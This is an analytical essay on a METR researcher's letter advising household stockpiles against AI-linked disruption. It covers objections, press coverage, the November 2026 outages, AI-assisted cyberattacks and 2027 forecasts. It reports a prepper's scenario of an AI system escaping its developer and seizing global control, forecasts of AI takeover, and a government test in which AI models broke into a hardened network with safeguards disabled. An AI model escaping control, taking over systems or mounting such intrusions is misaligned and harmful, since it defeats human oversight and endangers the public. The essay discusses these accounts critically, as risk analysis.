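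## Objections: unnecessary, insufficient, beside the point or harmful

Americans were already arguing about stockpiling when Jurkovic posted the letter. A run of outages in mid-November had sent shoppers to the warehouse stores. Most of the objections below come from that argument or earlier ones, and were about household supplies in general rather than Jurkovic's letter. They are still relevant to his advice, since a family deciding whether to buy the food and water faces the same questions whoever suggested it.

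### Unnecessary

Vice President JD Vance was the most prominent person to tell Americans they didn't need to stock up. On Fox News on 16 November, Laura Ingraham asked him whether people should be "prepping for something" after the grounding of US flights and a global Microsoft outage (Ray 2026, *JD Vance Dismisses Fears of Impending Crisis After Tech Outages*). Vance said that friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and that his answer was no because "We do not see some crisis coming down" (Lotz 2026, *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*). He also said that "you have to be prepared for everything" (John 2026, *JD Vance says Americans don’t need to stock up*), so his position was less absolute than the headlines suggested.

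Vance sees intelligence that the public doesn't, so the fact that he expects no crisis is some evidence against one. It is stronger evidence against a planned attack, which agencies might detect in advance, than against a faulty software update, which surprises even the company that installs it. A family can also have good reason to keep supplies without expecting a crisis. On the earlier estimate, a stock of food that the family eats and replaces breaks even at a yearly chance of need below 1 per cent, and Vance did not say that the chance was that low.

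In September the Pentagon announced a plan called FORTRESS, which would require major military bases in the continental United States to keep essential operations going unaided for at least 90 days. Vance defended such planning by saying that it "doesn't mean a crisis is around the corner", and the same defence applies to households that store food.

John also spoke to Baruch Fischhoff, an expert on risk at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that Americans' trust in the federal government is far from guaranteed. Vance could therefore be right about the danger and still fail to reassure anyone.

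Official reassurance is weaker evidence if officials would be likely to give it even when a crisis was coming. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a serious crisis is coming, and is sure that officials would say "no crisis" if there were none. If she thinks they would say it only 20 per cent of the time when a crisis was coming, hearing it should lower her estimate to about 1 per cent. If she thinks they would say it 90 per cent of the time, to prevent a panic, her estimate should fall only to about 4.5 per cent.

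Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a less successful attempt at reassurance on CNN on 22 November. Asked whether it was time to stock up, he praised Americans' resilience during COVID. Ma (2026), in *Should you stock up to prepare for outages?*, pointed out that Americans had then hoarded so much that shops rationed toilet paper. When pressed on what people should do, Clayton said they could prepare "by knowing that systems are going to be upgraded", and that the upgrades might interrupt services for a time. Possible interruptions are a reason to keep some food and cash at home, though he didn't intend them as one. Ma also describes two worried FEMA officials, both anonymous, one of whom had withdrawn extra cash. Neither seems to have found Washington's reassurance sufficient, though two people are too few to generalise from.

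Neil Steinberg, a columnist at the Chicago Sun-Times, doubts the danger itself. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, he writes that one of his neighbours is worried about AI and another is storing freeze-dried food, and he wonders whether the fear is that AI will eat all the food. He put the title's question to Gemini, Google's AI model. Its answer covered AI systems that pursue a badly chosen goal, systems that nobody can switch off, people who use AI to design pathogens, and societies that come to depend on automated systems they no longer understand.

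Steinberg objects that much of this already happens without AI. He adds that in his lifetime people have predicted doom from nuclear war, overpopulation, famine and a new ice age, "yet here we are".

Steinberg's question about the mechanism is fair, and Gemini's last scenario contains an answer. A failure spreading through automated systems could stop food distribution, which would explain the freeze-dried food, but Steinberg moves on to insurance companies that let software refuse claims. His list of failed predictions is some evidence against forecasts of human extinction, though weaker than it seems, because a correct forecast would leave no one to record it. The list is very little evidence against the risk of ordinary outages. It also includes pandemics, one of which did happen and emptied store shelves.

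His remark that people fear sharks and not heart attacks is a better argument. A family without a working smoke alarm should buy one before 56 gallons of water. But an alarm costs perhaps $20, so most families would still have as much reason to buy the supplies afterward.

### Insufficient

Committed preppers, who store supplies for a long collapse of society, think two weeks is far too little. James Wesley Rawles, the founder of SurvivalBlog, sets out a worst case in 12 daily steps in *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, which he wrote before the summer of 2026. An AI system escapes from its developer on day 1 and spreads around the world on day 2. It attacks banks and payment systems on day 7, and on day 9 it attacks the infrastructure of countries that won't cooperate. By day 12 it has declared world peace and launched a global digital currency. Rawles acknowledges that this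 might instead take years, or minutes.

In that story, a family would start eating its stored food in the second week and finish it in the fourth, with the AI system still in charge. Rawles therefore recommends an off-grid farm well away from any city, with gravity-fed spring water and stocks of long-lasting food. He thought the spring and summer of 2026 might be the last chance to move.

A former Defense Intelligence Agency staffer, Farijah "Doc" St. Clair, reached a similar conclusion without relying on AI. His 27 October post on X had more than 1.7 million views within a day, according to Raw Story's *'Something is brewing'* (2026). In *Your window to prepare, even with the basics, is closing*, St. Clair (2026) argued that public warnings come late because governments prepare their own leaders first. He saw the 90-day rule for military bases as the strongest signal yet, and predicted that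 official advice would soon grow from three days to a week, then a few weeks, then a couple of months. He wrote that Americans would be on their own because FEMA could not cope with a national emergency.

Official advice doesn't fit this pattern well. Germany's recommendation has gone down over the years, and Japan's request, six days after the post, was within the range St. Clair had already given for Europe. The 90-day rule is also weak evidence of what families need, because a base has to keep working through an emergency, while a family can queue at a water tanker or stay with relatives.

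St. Clair's doubts about FEMA are harder to dismiss, because slow help is the main reason to store more than three days' worth. How much more depends on how quickly the chance of a long disruption falls away. Let *D* be the number of days in a year on which a family has to live on its own supplies. With *n* days' worth in store, the number of those days it can expect to cover is

P(*D* ≥ 1) + P(*D* ≥ 2) + … + P(*D* ≥ *n*).

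An extra day's supply is useful only if a disruption lasts long enough for the family to need it, so the family should keep adding days until the next one costs more than its expected benefit. At the earlier estimate of $28 a year for two weeks of supplies, each day's supply costs $2 a year. If a day's supply would be worth $1,000 to a family with nothing else to eat or drink, it is worth keeping when the yearly chance of needing it is above 0.2 per cent.

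Most outages end within days, so for most people the chance of needing another day's supplies eventually becomes too low to justify storing them. Someone who thinks this happens at the tenth day should store less than Jurkovic advises, and someone who thinks it happens at the thirtieth should store more. For Rawles, the chance hardly drops at all. If the shops never reopen after an AI takeover, supplies for day 90 are almost as likely to be needed as supplies for day 15, and no stock of food is big enough, so his farm does follow from his forecast.

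The farm might not help against the AI system Rawles describes, which controls nearly all surveillance and ruins anyone who encourages resistance. A spring and a vegetable garden would protect a family only if the system ignored the family, and Rawles gives no reason to expect that.

Storing for longer also gets difficult quickly. At the quantities used earlier, ninety days of supplies for four people would include 360 gallons of water, weighing about 1.4 tonnes, and cost roughly $1,300. Two weeks' worth still helps in a three-month emergency, because it covers the first two weeks, when relief is least organised, and gives the family time to find out how bad things are. The family can also make the food last longer by eating smaller portions, but it can't do the same with drinking water.

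### Beside the point

Another objection is that only political action, not stockpiling, can reduce the danger. After mentioning the British advice to families, Xaman (2026) wrote in a Substack chat on 14 November, "One expert says stockpiling won't save you, but three demands to Congress might".

According to *The Eight Most Dangerous Weeks* (Xaman, 2026), Robert Pape, a scholar of political violence, fears war in the period between the midterm elections and 3 January, when the new Congress takes its seats. He compares a great power that is losing a war to a roulette player who doubles the stake after each loss, and he expects the Trump administration to be tempted to launch more strikes on Iran. A few people decide whether a crisis of that kind gets worse, so it makes sense to put pressure on them.

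The argument applies easily to AI. A few companies and governments decide how fast to build more capable systems, and storing food at home won't slow them down. Jurkovic would agree, since his own main remedy was political. The objection conflicts with his advice only if storing food gets in the way of political action.

In money and time it barely does. The supplies cost about $200 and perhaps an afternoon, and writing to a member of Congress takes less than an hour. The two also do different jobs. Suppose that a slowdown would cut the risk of humanity's destruction or disempowerment from 50 to 10 per cent, as in the earlier invented example, and that one letter raises the chance of a slowdown by one in a billion. The expected number of people whom the letter spares is

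8,000,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.000000001 = 3.2.

For the letter writer's own family of four, the same calculation gives less than two billionths of a person. Writing a letter is therefore a good use of an hour for someone who cares about everybody, but it does almost nothing to protect one household. Storing food and water helps protect the household but does little for everyone else.

A more serious worry is that stockpiling could distract people from other precautions. The psychologist Elke Weber described what she called single-action bias, in which people take one step against a threat, feel less anxious, and then neglect other steps that would help. A parent who has stored water in the garage might feel that the AI problem is under control. Stockpiling could also have the opposite effect, because someone who stores 56 gallons of water has to think about why. Nobody appears to have tested which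 effect is larger for AI, and it probably varies from person to person.

Governments face a similar temptation. Asking families to store water is much cheaper than making water companies replace insecure control systems, and a minister who has issued the advice may feel less pressure to get the systems replaced. This is a good reason to judge a government by more than its checklists, but it gives families little reason not to store water, since going without it would put no pressure on the minister.

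### Harmful

The last objection is that the advice is harmful because it might set off panic buying, frighten people, or help those who have money and storage space at the expense of those who don't.

Panic buying had already begun when the letter appeared. CBS News reported in *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* that sales of generators, canned goods and similar supplies had surged at Costco and Walmart. Wilkins (2026) reported in *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* that generators were selling out on Costco's website. Byron Walker, the founder of Survival Frog, a retailer of emergency food and equipment, told Lotz that its sales between 27 October and 16 November were 450 per cent higher than in the preceding weeks, and that most of the recent buyers were new customers.

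It is less clear that advice was the cause. Walker credits the British and EU advice to households, along with the Pentagon's 90-day plan. David Bellinger, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, attributed some of the buying at Costco to apocalyptic talk on social media. The outages also happened during Walker's three weeks, so his figures can't separate the effect of official advice from that of watching banks and airlines fail.

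*Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) used records of what a panel of British households bought before and during the first wave of COVID. Demand for food staples and household supplies jumped in the days before the 2020 lockdown, mostly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount per trip rose only slightly. The market research firm Kantar found the same at the time, reporting that only 3 per cent of people buying dried pasta, and 6 per cent of those buying liquid soap, took home extraordinary quantities. The shops were emptied by millions of people each buying a little more rather than by hoarders.

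Garbe, Rau and Toppe (2020) surveyed 996 adults in 22 countries online in late March 2020. Those who felt more threatened by COVID stockpiled more toilet paper. But perceived threat and personality together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in stockpiling, and a survey at a single moment can't show that frightening people makes them stockpile. A letter that warns of possible mass casualties and then recommends two weeks of food might still be a worse way to give the advice than a dull government leaflet.

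If many small purchases in the same week cause shortages, then reasonable advice like Jurkovic's can cause one even if nobody behaves badly. But the same purchases do no harm when people spread them over several months, and they may prevent a rush later.

Suppose each household normally buys one week's food every week, and shops can supply at most 1.3 weeks' worth per household each week by using their reserves and ordering more. If every household tries to buy two extra weeks of food at once, demand rises to three weeks' worth per household and the shelves empty. If they spread the extra purchases over 20 weeks, demand rises to only 1.1 weeks' worth, which the shops can supply.

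Then a crisis comes, and every household without a store tries to buy one extra week's food, while those with a store shop as usual. If *s* is the share of households with a store, average demand is

2 − *s*.

If no households have stored supplies, demand is 2 weeks' worth per household and the shops fall short by 0.7 weeks' worth per household. If half have stored supplies, the shortfall is 0.2. If 70 per cent do, there is no shortfall.

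The model understates how much people with full cupboards would buy in a crisis, since some of them would stock up further. If everyone with a store bought an extra half-week's food, the shortfall with half the households stocked would be 0.45, still below 0.7. Buying ahead would make the shortage worse only if people with stores bought more in a crisis than people without them. That could happen if storing food made people more anxious, but it seems unlikely to be common.

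On this account, the weak point of the advice is its timing. The letter appeared during a buying rush, and the press accounts of it mention no suggestion to buy slowly. A reader who bought two weeks of rice and water at Costco that weekend would have added a little to the shortage, which buying an extra bag of rice each week until spring would have avoided. Timing matters for cash too. If each of the roughly 130 million American households withdrew $300, the total would be about $39 billion, a tiny fraction of bank deposits and no threat to a sound bank. But cash machines are stocked for ordinary demand, and many would run out if everyone came in the same week.

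Evidence supports the charge of unfairness. O'Connell and colleagues found that households in every social group bought more before lockdown, but that the increase was largest among wealthier ones. In a rush, people who can spend $200 today get the food, and those waiting for payday get what is left. Preparedness is also uneven in calmer times. *Household Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2012) reported telephone surveys of adults in 14 states between 2006 and 2010. About 83 per cent said that their household had three days of food, but only 54 per cent said that it had three days of water. People tend to overstate their preparedness in such surveys, so the true figures may be lower. Members of minorities and people who did not speak English were less likely to be prepared.

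Telling richer families not to store anything would do little for poorer ones, because both would then be queuing for the same supplies in an emergency. It would help more if well-off households bought early and governments or charities gave supplies to people who can't afford them. Lack of storage space is harder to solve, because space can't be handed out like food and water.

Advice to stockpile may also change how people see their neighbours. St. Clair tells readers to "prepare quietly" and describes hungry crowds leaving the cities to take what others have stored. A blogger at nouspique, a personal blog, objects to this picture, remembering a long power cut as a time of stillness when people went for walks and talked to strangers under the stars. The blogger argues that a government that tells people to hoard assumes the worst of them and denies that they depend on one another. Decades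 of disaster research mostly support the blogger, since cooperation after a disaster is far more common than looting, though much of that research concerns places where outside help arrived fairly soon.

The blogger advises people to stockpile if they must, so that they have enough to give away. Krystal, an online prepping coach, makes a similar point in favor of prepping, telling Lotz that each prepared person is one fewer to worry about in a crisis. Two weeks of food for a family of four would also feed that family and four neighbors for one week.

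## How the letter was reported and received

News sites in several languages repeated Jurkovic's warning within two days. Their articles contain almost no replies to it and no named person's opinion of the food, water and cash. *एआई हो रहा बेकाबू* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, says the letter had 809,000 views on X by Friday 27 November, the day after he posted it. St. Clair's October post urging Americans to prepare had more than twice as many views within a day. A view only means the post appeared on somebody's screen, so neither figure shows how many people read or followed the advice.

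### What the headlines chose

News outlets could lead with a crisis in 2027 or with the even odds given for 2030. The advice to keep supplies fit the 2027 story much better, and the outlets that gave it most prominence mostly led with that year. Khabar Agency's *باحث في سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذر من أزمة عالمية محتملة بحلول عام 2027* (2026), from Yemen, also led with 2027 but left the supplies out of its headline. Pudhari News' *AI SAFETY ALERT* (2026), in Marathi, led with 2030.

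| Outlet or writer | Date | Main point of the headline | Where the supplies appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akila News | 27 November | A disaster bigger than COVID will come in 2027, so keep cash and stocks at home | Headline and first paragraph |
| RT en Español | 27 November | A "terrifying letter" doubts that we will reach the next Thanksgiving | Directly under the headline, and in the last paragraph |
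| Deccan Chronicle, from the Indian agency ANI | 28 November | AI poses a 50 per cent risk to humanity by 2030 | Not in the headline or subheading |
| Jagran | 28 November | Experts warn of a crisis bigger than COVID in 2027 | Directly under the headline, and in the opening |
| Khabar Agency | 28 November | A researcher warns of a possible world crisis by 2027 | Not in the headline |
| Pudhari News | 28 November | How likely is AI to take away human rights by 2030? | Not in the headline |
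| Faisal | 28 November | Humanity faces a "coin toss" on survival by 2030 without a slowdown | Near the end |

The two articles that most emphasised the supplies gave readers the least help in judging the risk. Jagran opens by asking readers to imagine that their bank has stopped working and they are short of food, but gives neither of Jurkovic's probabilities. Akila News leaves out the coin toss and garbles the 5 to 20 per cent, though it does tell readers that Jurkovic did not offer that figure as exact or scientific. RT en Español includes the coin toss and its condition about a slowdown, but omits the nearer-term estimate of 5 to 20 per cent and doesn't mention that the numbers are personal judgments. Only Faisal includes both estimates and that caveat.

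Several headlines are also less careful than the letter. Akila News writes in its headline that the disaster "will" come, but in its first paragraph only that it could. The Deccan Chronicle drops the condition about a slowdown. Faisal's headline keeps the condition but reduces "destroyed or disempowered" to a question of survival. Pudhari News changes disempowerment to a loss of human rights and leaves the condition out of its headline, though its summary includes it.

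Jagran's headline refers to "experts", although the advice came from one researcher. Because of a slip in wording, the article also literally says that COVID could become a bigger threat than AI in 2027. Most readers would probably guess what the writer meant, but the slip is another reason not to rely on a single translation of the letter.

### How "5 to 20 per cent" became "may not live"

Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, ran a headline that Americans "may not live" to the next Thanksgiving. Jurkovic had put the chance of missing the 2027 holidays at 5 to 20 per cent, which included severe disruption that people would survive. In its headline, Breitbart mentioned only death and left out the probability.

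Jurkovic's opening line made this easier because it expressed doubt about the next Thanksgiving without giving a figure. Some retellings also made the line darker. In Spanish, he is unsure that "we" will reach the day. Jagran says he is unsure that we will still be alive by then. Akila News omits the holiday and says he doubts whether they will be alive to see the next disaster.

Readers can't tell from the phrase "may not live" whether the danger is 1 per cent or 90. The phrase is hard to call false, since about three million Americans die in an ordinary year. But Jurkovic's own range leaves an 80 to 95 per cent chance that the holidays go ahead, and a headline with that figure would have given a very different impression of the letter.

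### Breitbart's criticism of METR

Breitbart spread the warning while attacking Jurkovic's employer, METR, for its ties to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have long funded research on AI risk. RT en Español made a similar but milder connection by linking, in the middle of its article, to a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under a title that refers to the company's "sect".

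It is fair to ask about METR's ties to AI companies, because it depends on them for access to their models and could be reluctant to offend them. Before the letter, METR said it took no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. That addresses the charge that a company can buy a result, but not the concern about access. The accounts by Faisal, RT en Español and Akila News include no METR statement about the letter.

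The criticism is weaker against the letter itself, because Jurkovic gave the estimates as his own and asked for rules that would slow the leading developers, including Anthropic. A suspicious reader could reply that strict rules sometimes protect established companies from new rivals. The case for keeping food at home doesn't depend on METR's independence, since the Red Cross also recommends a two-week supply.

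### Replies to the forecasts and to the supplies

A second Akila News article on 27 November claimed in its headline that the warning had caused a huge uproar. The outlet's longer article that day says the letter shook the whole world, but doesn't name anyone who was shaken. Khabar Agency's summary calls the warning controversial. These descriptions are poor evidence of what the public thought.

In a passage on other experts' views, Jagran quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that developers are quickly building systems they do not know how to control, and Geoffrey Hinton as saying that AI could be more intelligent than humans within a few years. These are general warnings that do not mention Jurkovic or the letter, and Jagran does not say when they were made.

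Faisal likewise mentions earlier warnings alongside the letter. A UN panel of scientists issued a short paper in September on how AI might escape human control, and some 400 scientists asked in October for an international body to oversee the technology. Jurkovic is therefore not alone in fearing a loss of control, but both warnings came before his letter, so they can't be endorsements of his odds. Faisal does not connect either of them with household supplies.

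Mowshowitz's newsletter was a more likely place for a considered reply, but the long summary of the week that opened *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 3 December, did not mention the letter. He had just returned from a vacation and wrote that he was still behind, so the omission is weak evidence of his opinion of it. His advice to "take sensible precautions" was about new advances in codebreaking, and the precaution he named was for readers to upgrade their cryptography.

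## How likely a long disruption is in 2027

Most of Jurkovic's critics doubt that a long outage is coming, though they would accept that food and water at home help in one. A household would use up two weeks of supplies only if an essential service stayed down for many days and the outage also cut off the other ways people could get what they need. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and more common, but very little that it was making outages longer.

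### What failed in November 2026

The outages that sent Americans to the warehouse stores were short.

| System | Date | When it returned | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (email and office tools) | 12 November | After 23 hours 50 minutes | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy traffic |
| US air traffic control network | 13 November | After more than four hours | Two types of router that could not work together |
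| JPMorgan Chase payments | 16 November | Later the same day | A software bug |
| Apple's App Store and other services | 17 November | The same day | A faulty internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) internal network | 17 November | By 20 November | Maintenance, or security patching |

A family would have come through all of them without opening a tin.

Microsoft's failure kept most affected users out of their mailboxes for almost a day, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto its email servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft wrote that its systems could normally handle all of this at once, but a defect in Windows made the overloaded servers stop responding.

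The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide on 13 November, for longer than at any time since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between routers, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, replied that its device "did not fail" (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). Neither company blames AI, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. A technician's misconfigured router caused a smaller FAA outage in 2009, long before anyone could have suspected AI.

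Two prominent people did blame AI for the run of failures. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", using the Trump administration's term for AI, short for superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reports that the idea came from a tech-industry contact whom Mullin would not name. The contact thought that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. In the same interview Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain there was no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of AI companies, shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were being candid.

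An intuition and an anonymous theory are weak evidence. The explanations from Microsoft and L3Harris are somewhat stronger, because each embarrasses the company that gave it, and blaming outside attackers might have been a better excuse. But Chase said only that the cause was "a software bug", which leaves open who or what wrote the faulty code.

In one case, there is better evidence that AI played an indirect role. In October, organisations hurried to repair flaws that AI had found in the web language PHP. Clayton, the intelligence director, said this patching had caused some NSA systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI contributed to that outage by finding flaws faster than people could safely repair them. More outages of this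 kind seem likely in 2027, though an operator that has just installed a bad patch usually knows where to look for the fault.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" of a connection between the failures, as John reported. Whether five in six days is too many for chance depends on what counts as a failure. If failures this serious happen independently and normally come twice a month, the chance of five or more in a given six days is about 1 in 16,000. If they come eight times a month, it is about 1 in 42, so a run like this should happen roughly once a year. The higher rate is probably more accurate, because after the first two failures journalists were listing problems they might have ignored in a quieter week, such as a few hours' trouble with Apple Music.

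### Attacks on essential services

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported "a marked rise" since September in real-world attacks that use AI. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were working faster and more cheaply, taking minutes to find mistakes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Their activity was easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might not last.

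Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements may be about different things, since attackers could be using AI more often without succeeding more often. But the later statement is better evidence than a forecast because it is based on incidents that organisations had reported.

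The clearest evidence of what AI can do came in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had asked the two OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network that it had hardened and built with no deliberate way in. Both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

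The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real water company would have staff who might notice an intruder, although many water companies have older and weaker systems than the one in the test.

The low cost may matter more than the success rate. Small utilities have been partly protected because skilled attackers have limited time and prefer bigger targets. At $168 an attempt, trying a thousand networks would cost $168,000, which a criminal group could afford, and some attempts would succeed even if most failed.

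The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The first such attack could therefore come as late as 2028, after the year Jurkovic was most worried about.

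An attack on a service doesn't necessarily stop it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will probably not change what hostile actors want. Criminals mostly want money, which they can often get by stealing data or locking a company's office computers without interrupting its service. Hostile states may prefer to keep their access secret until a war. The autumn's confirmed break-ins fit this pattern. Intruders reached an unclassified CIA system and the European Commission, but neither break-in cut off anyone's water. The attack on refrigerators in French grocery stores came closest to the kind of harm that household supplies are for, but people could still shop elsewhere.

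An AI-assisted attack will therefore probably interrupt an essential service somewhere in 2027. Criminals and states were already interrupting essential services before AI could help them much. Whether the interruption lasts long enough to matter depends on the people who have to restore the service.

### How long recovery takes

The table compares five earlier disruptions. The last three columns show whether each would have used up three, ten or fourteen days of the relevant supplies if the household had received no help and found nothing in the shops.

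| Event and service | Cause | Recovery time | 3 days | 10 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025: power | Voltage surge that spread through the grid | Less than a day in most places | No | No | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024: business computers | Faulty security update | About six days for 97% of machines, much less for many | No | No | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021: fuel | Criminal attack on office computers | Five days to restart, eight to normal | Yes | No | No |
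| Texas freeze, 2021: power | Extreme cold | About three days for the worst-hit homes | Just | No | No |
| Texas freeze, 2021: safe tap water | Power cuts and burst pipes | Four days in Houston, six in Austin | Yes | No | No |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024: running water in Asheville | Floods that destroyed water mains | About three weeks for most customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024: drinkable tap water in Asheville | Floods that also muddied the reservoir | 53 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

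Only the flood caused a disruption long enough to use up a two-week store. In Asheville, North Carolina, it washed away the large pipes that carried water from the main reservoir, and crews had to rebuild roads before they could lay new ones. Software faults tend to end much sooner because engineers can reverse a change or restore a backup. CrowdStrike, a security company, withdrew its bad update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because staff had to fix many of the 8.5 million affected computers in person.

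Recovery can take longer after an attack than after an accident, because attackers may destroy backups or still be inside the system when engineers try to restart it. Even so, well-known attacks on essential services have mostly caused short outages. In December 2015, an attack on three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 225,000 customers, and engineers restored power within six hours by operating switches manually. In December 2023, another attack shut down Kyivstar, a mobile network with about 24 million customers, and full service took around eight days to return. Cash could have been useful to Kyivstar's customers while they had no signal, but most could still buy food and had running water.

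The Ukrainian engineers' equipment was old enough for people to operate without computers, an advantage that more modern companies may lack. A utility that has automated its controls and let its experienced staff go would recover more slowly, largely regardless of the attacker's skill.

Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the US East Coast's fuel, partly because it feared that the attack would spread, although the pipeline's controls had not failed. The FAA likewise stopped flights "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. An operator that cannot tell how far an intruder has got may turn everything off to be safe. Such shutdowns could become more common as AI makes break-ins more common, but an operator can end one as soon as it is confident that the system is clean.

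A short list of famous cases can't show how often long outages happen, and past recovery times may be a poor guide if AI-assisted attackers do something new. The main worry is physical damage, because a large power transformer can take two years or more to replace. If an attack destroyed many at once, recovery would be closer to Asheville's slow recovery from Hurricane Helene than to the quick recovery from the CrowdStrike outage. None of the AI-assisted attacks reported in the autumn of 2026 did damage on that scale.

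The Texas grid operator later said that its system had been four minutes and 37 seconds from a complete collapse, which might have taken weeks or months to repair. The Iberian grid collapsed completely in 2025, and power was back by the next morning. But Spain could draw on hydroelectric dams and on connections with France and Morocco, while Texas has few connections with its neighbours and the cold had disabled many of its power stations. A complete blackout can therefore last less than a day or far more than two weeks, depending on what is left to restart the grid.

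The Texas freeze also suggests that the list of supplies is incomplete. The state counted 246 deaths, most of them from exposure to cold, so blankets and a safe way to heat one room would have saved more lives than stored food.

### Several services at once

A family can usually get around the loss of one service, but two weeks of supplies become much more useful when several fail together.

The most common reason for this is that the services all depend on power. In Texas, the power cuts stopped water pumps. They also stopped some of the equipment that supplied natural gas to power stations, which made the power shortage worse. In Asheville, flooding from a storm cut off water, electricity, roads and mobile phone masts, and many shops that reopened could take only cash. Jurkovic's list would be right for an emergency very close to that one.

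Shared software is a newer reason that many services could fail at once. CrowdStrike's update stopped airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on the same morning because they all used the same product. PHP is even more widely used, so a flaw that AI finds in it could expose thousands of organisations before they can fix it. But power stations and waterworks use many different control systems, many of them old and custom-built, and this variety has helped limit the damage from any one fault. Cheap AI labour could weaken that protection, because an attacker would no longer need a separate team of specialists for each system.

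The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave operators little time to step in. Microsoft's outage is a small example, and nobody had to intend harm for it to happen. When some of its servers stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, which is normally a sensible safeguard. Such accidents would have more chances to happen if AI changed software several times a day, which seems to be what Mullin's contact had in mind.

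The November failures were mostly not like this. Chase's trouble delayed transfers to and from other banks, but Microsoft's did not ground the planes, and the grounded planes did not stop payments. The failures happened in the same week but did not combine into a larger one. The most important connection in a two-week emergency is between electricity and water, and none of the November failures tested it.

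### Why forecasters single out 2027

On 5 November METR, Jurkovic's employer, published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Buck Shlegeris, head of the research organisation Redwood Research, the report found that AI tools were raising the rate of progress there by about 70 per cent. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Shlegeris and several others who brought their forecasts forward in response. Shlegeris gave about a one-in-three chance that within a year companies would build AI much smarter than humans in every way, and thought that such systems would probably take over.

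The forecaster Ajeya Cotra explained why a speed-up of this size could lead to something so dramatic. About a year of progress had taken AI from giving researchers modest help to nearly doubling their speed. At double the speed, the next such step should take half as long, and the one after that half as long again:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

This calculation implies that progress would become almost unlimited within a year. Cotra calls it naive and expects progress to reach limits eventually, though she thinks they are far away.

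The result is very sensitive to how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of speed needs *k* times as much progress as the one before. For *k* below 2, the total becomes

6*k* / (1 − *k*/2) months.

At *k* = 1 this gives Cotra's 12 months. At *k* = 1.5 it gives 36 months, and at *k* = 2 each doubling takes a full year, so the doublings never speed up. Measuring how fast research is going now can't determine *k*, so people can accept METR's figure and still disagree by years. Outsiders also have few ways to check the figure, because Anthropic redacted much of the report.

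Others were also concerned about 2027. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which humans lose control late in 2027, said that real progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Paul Christiano, whose estimate of a 20 per cent chance of severe disruption appeared earlier, said that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. On 22 November, Axios ran a column titled "AI 2027: The reckoning".

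Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027, or that life will become "seriously disrupted in highly unpleasant ways". His is one of the few forecasts to mention disruption separately from takeover, though he gives no probability for it.

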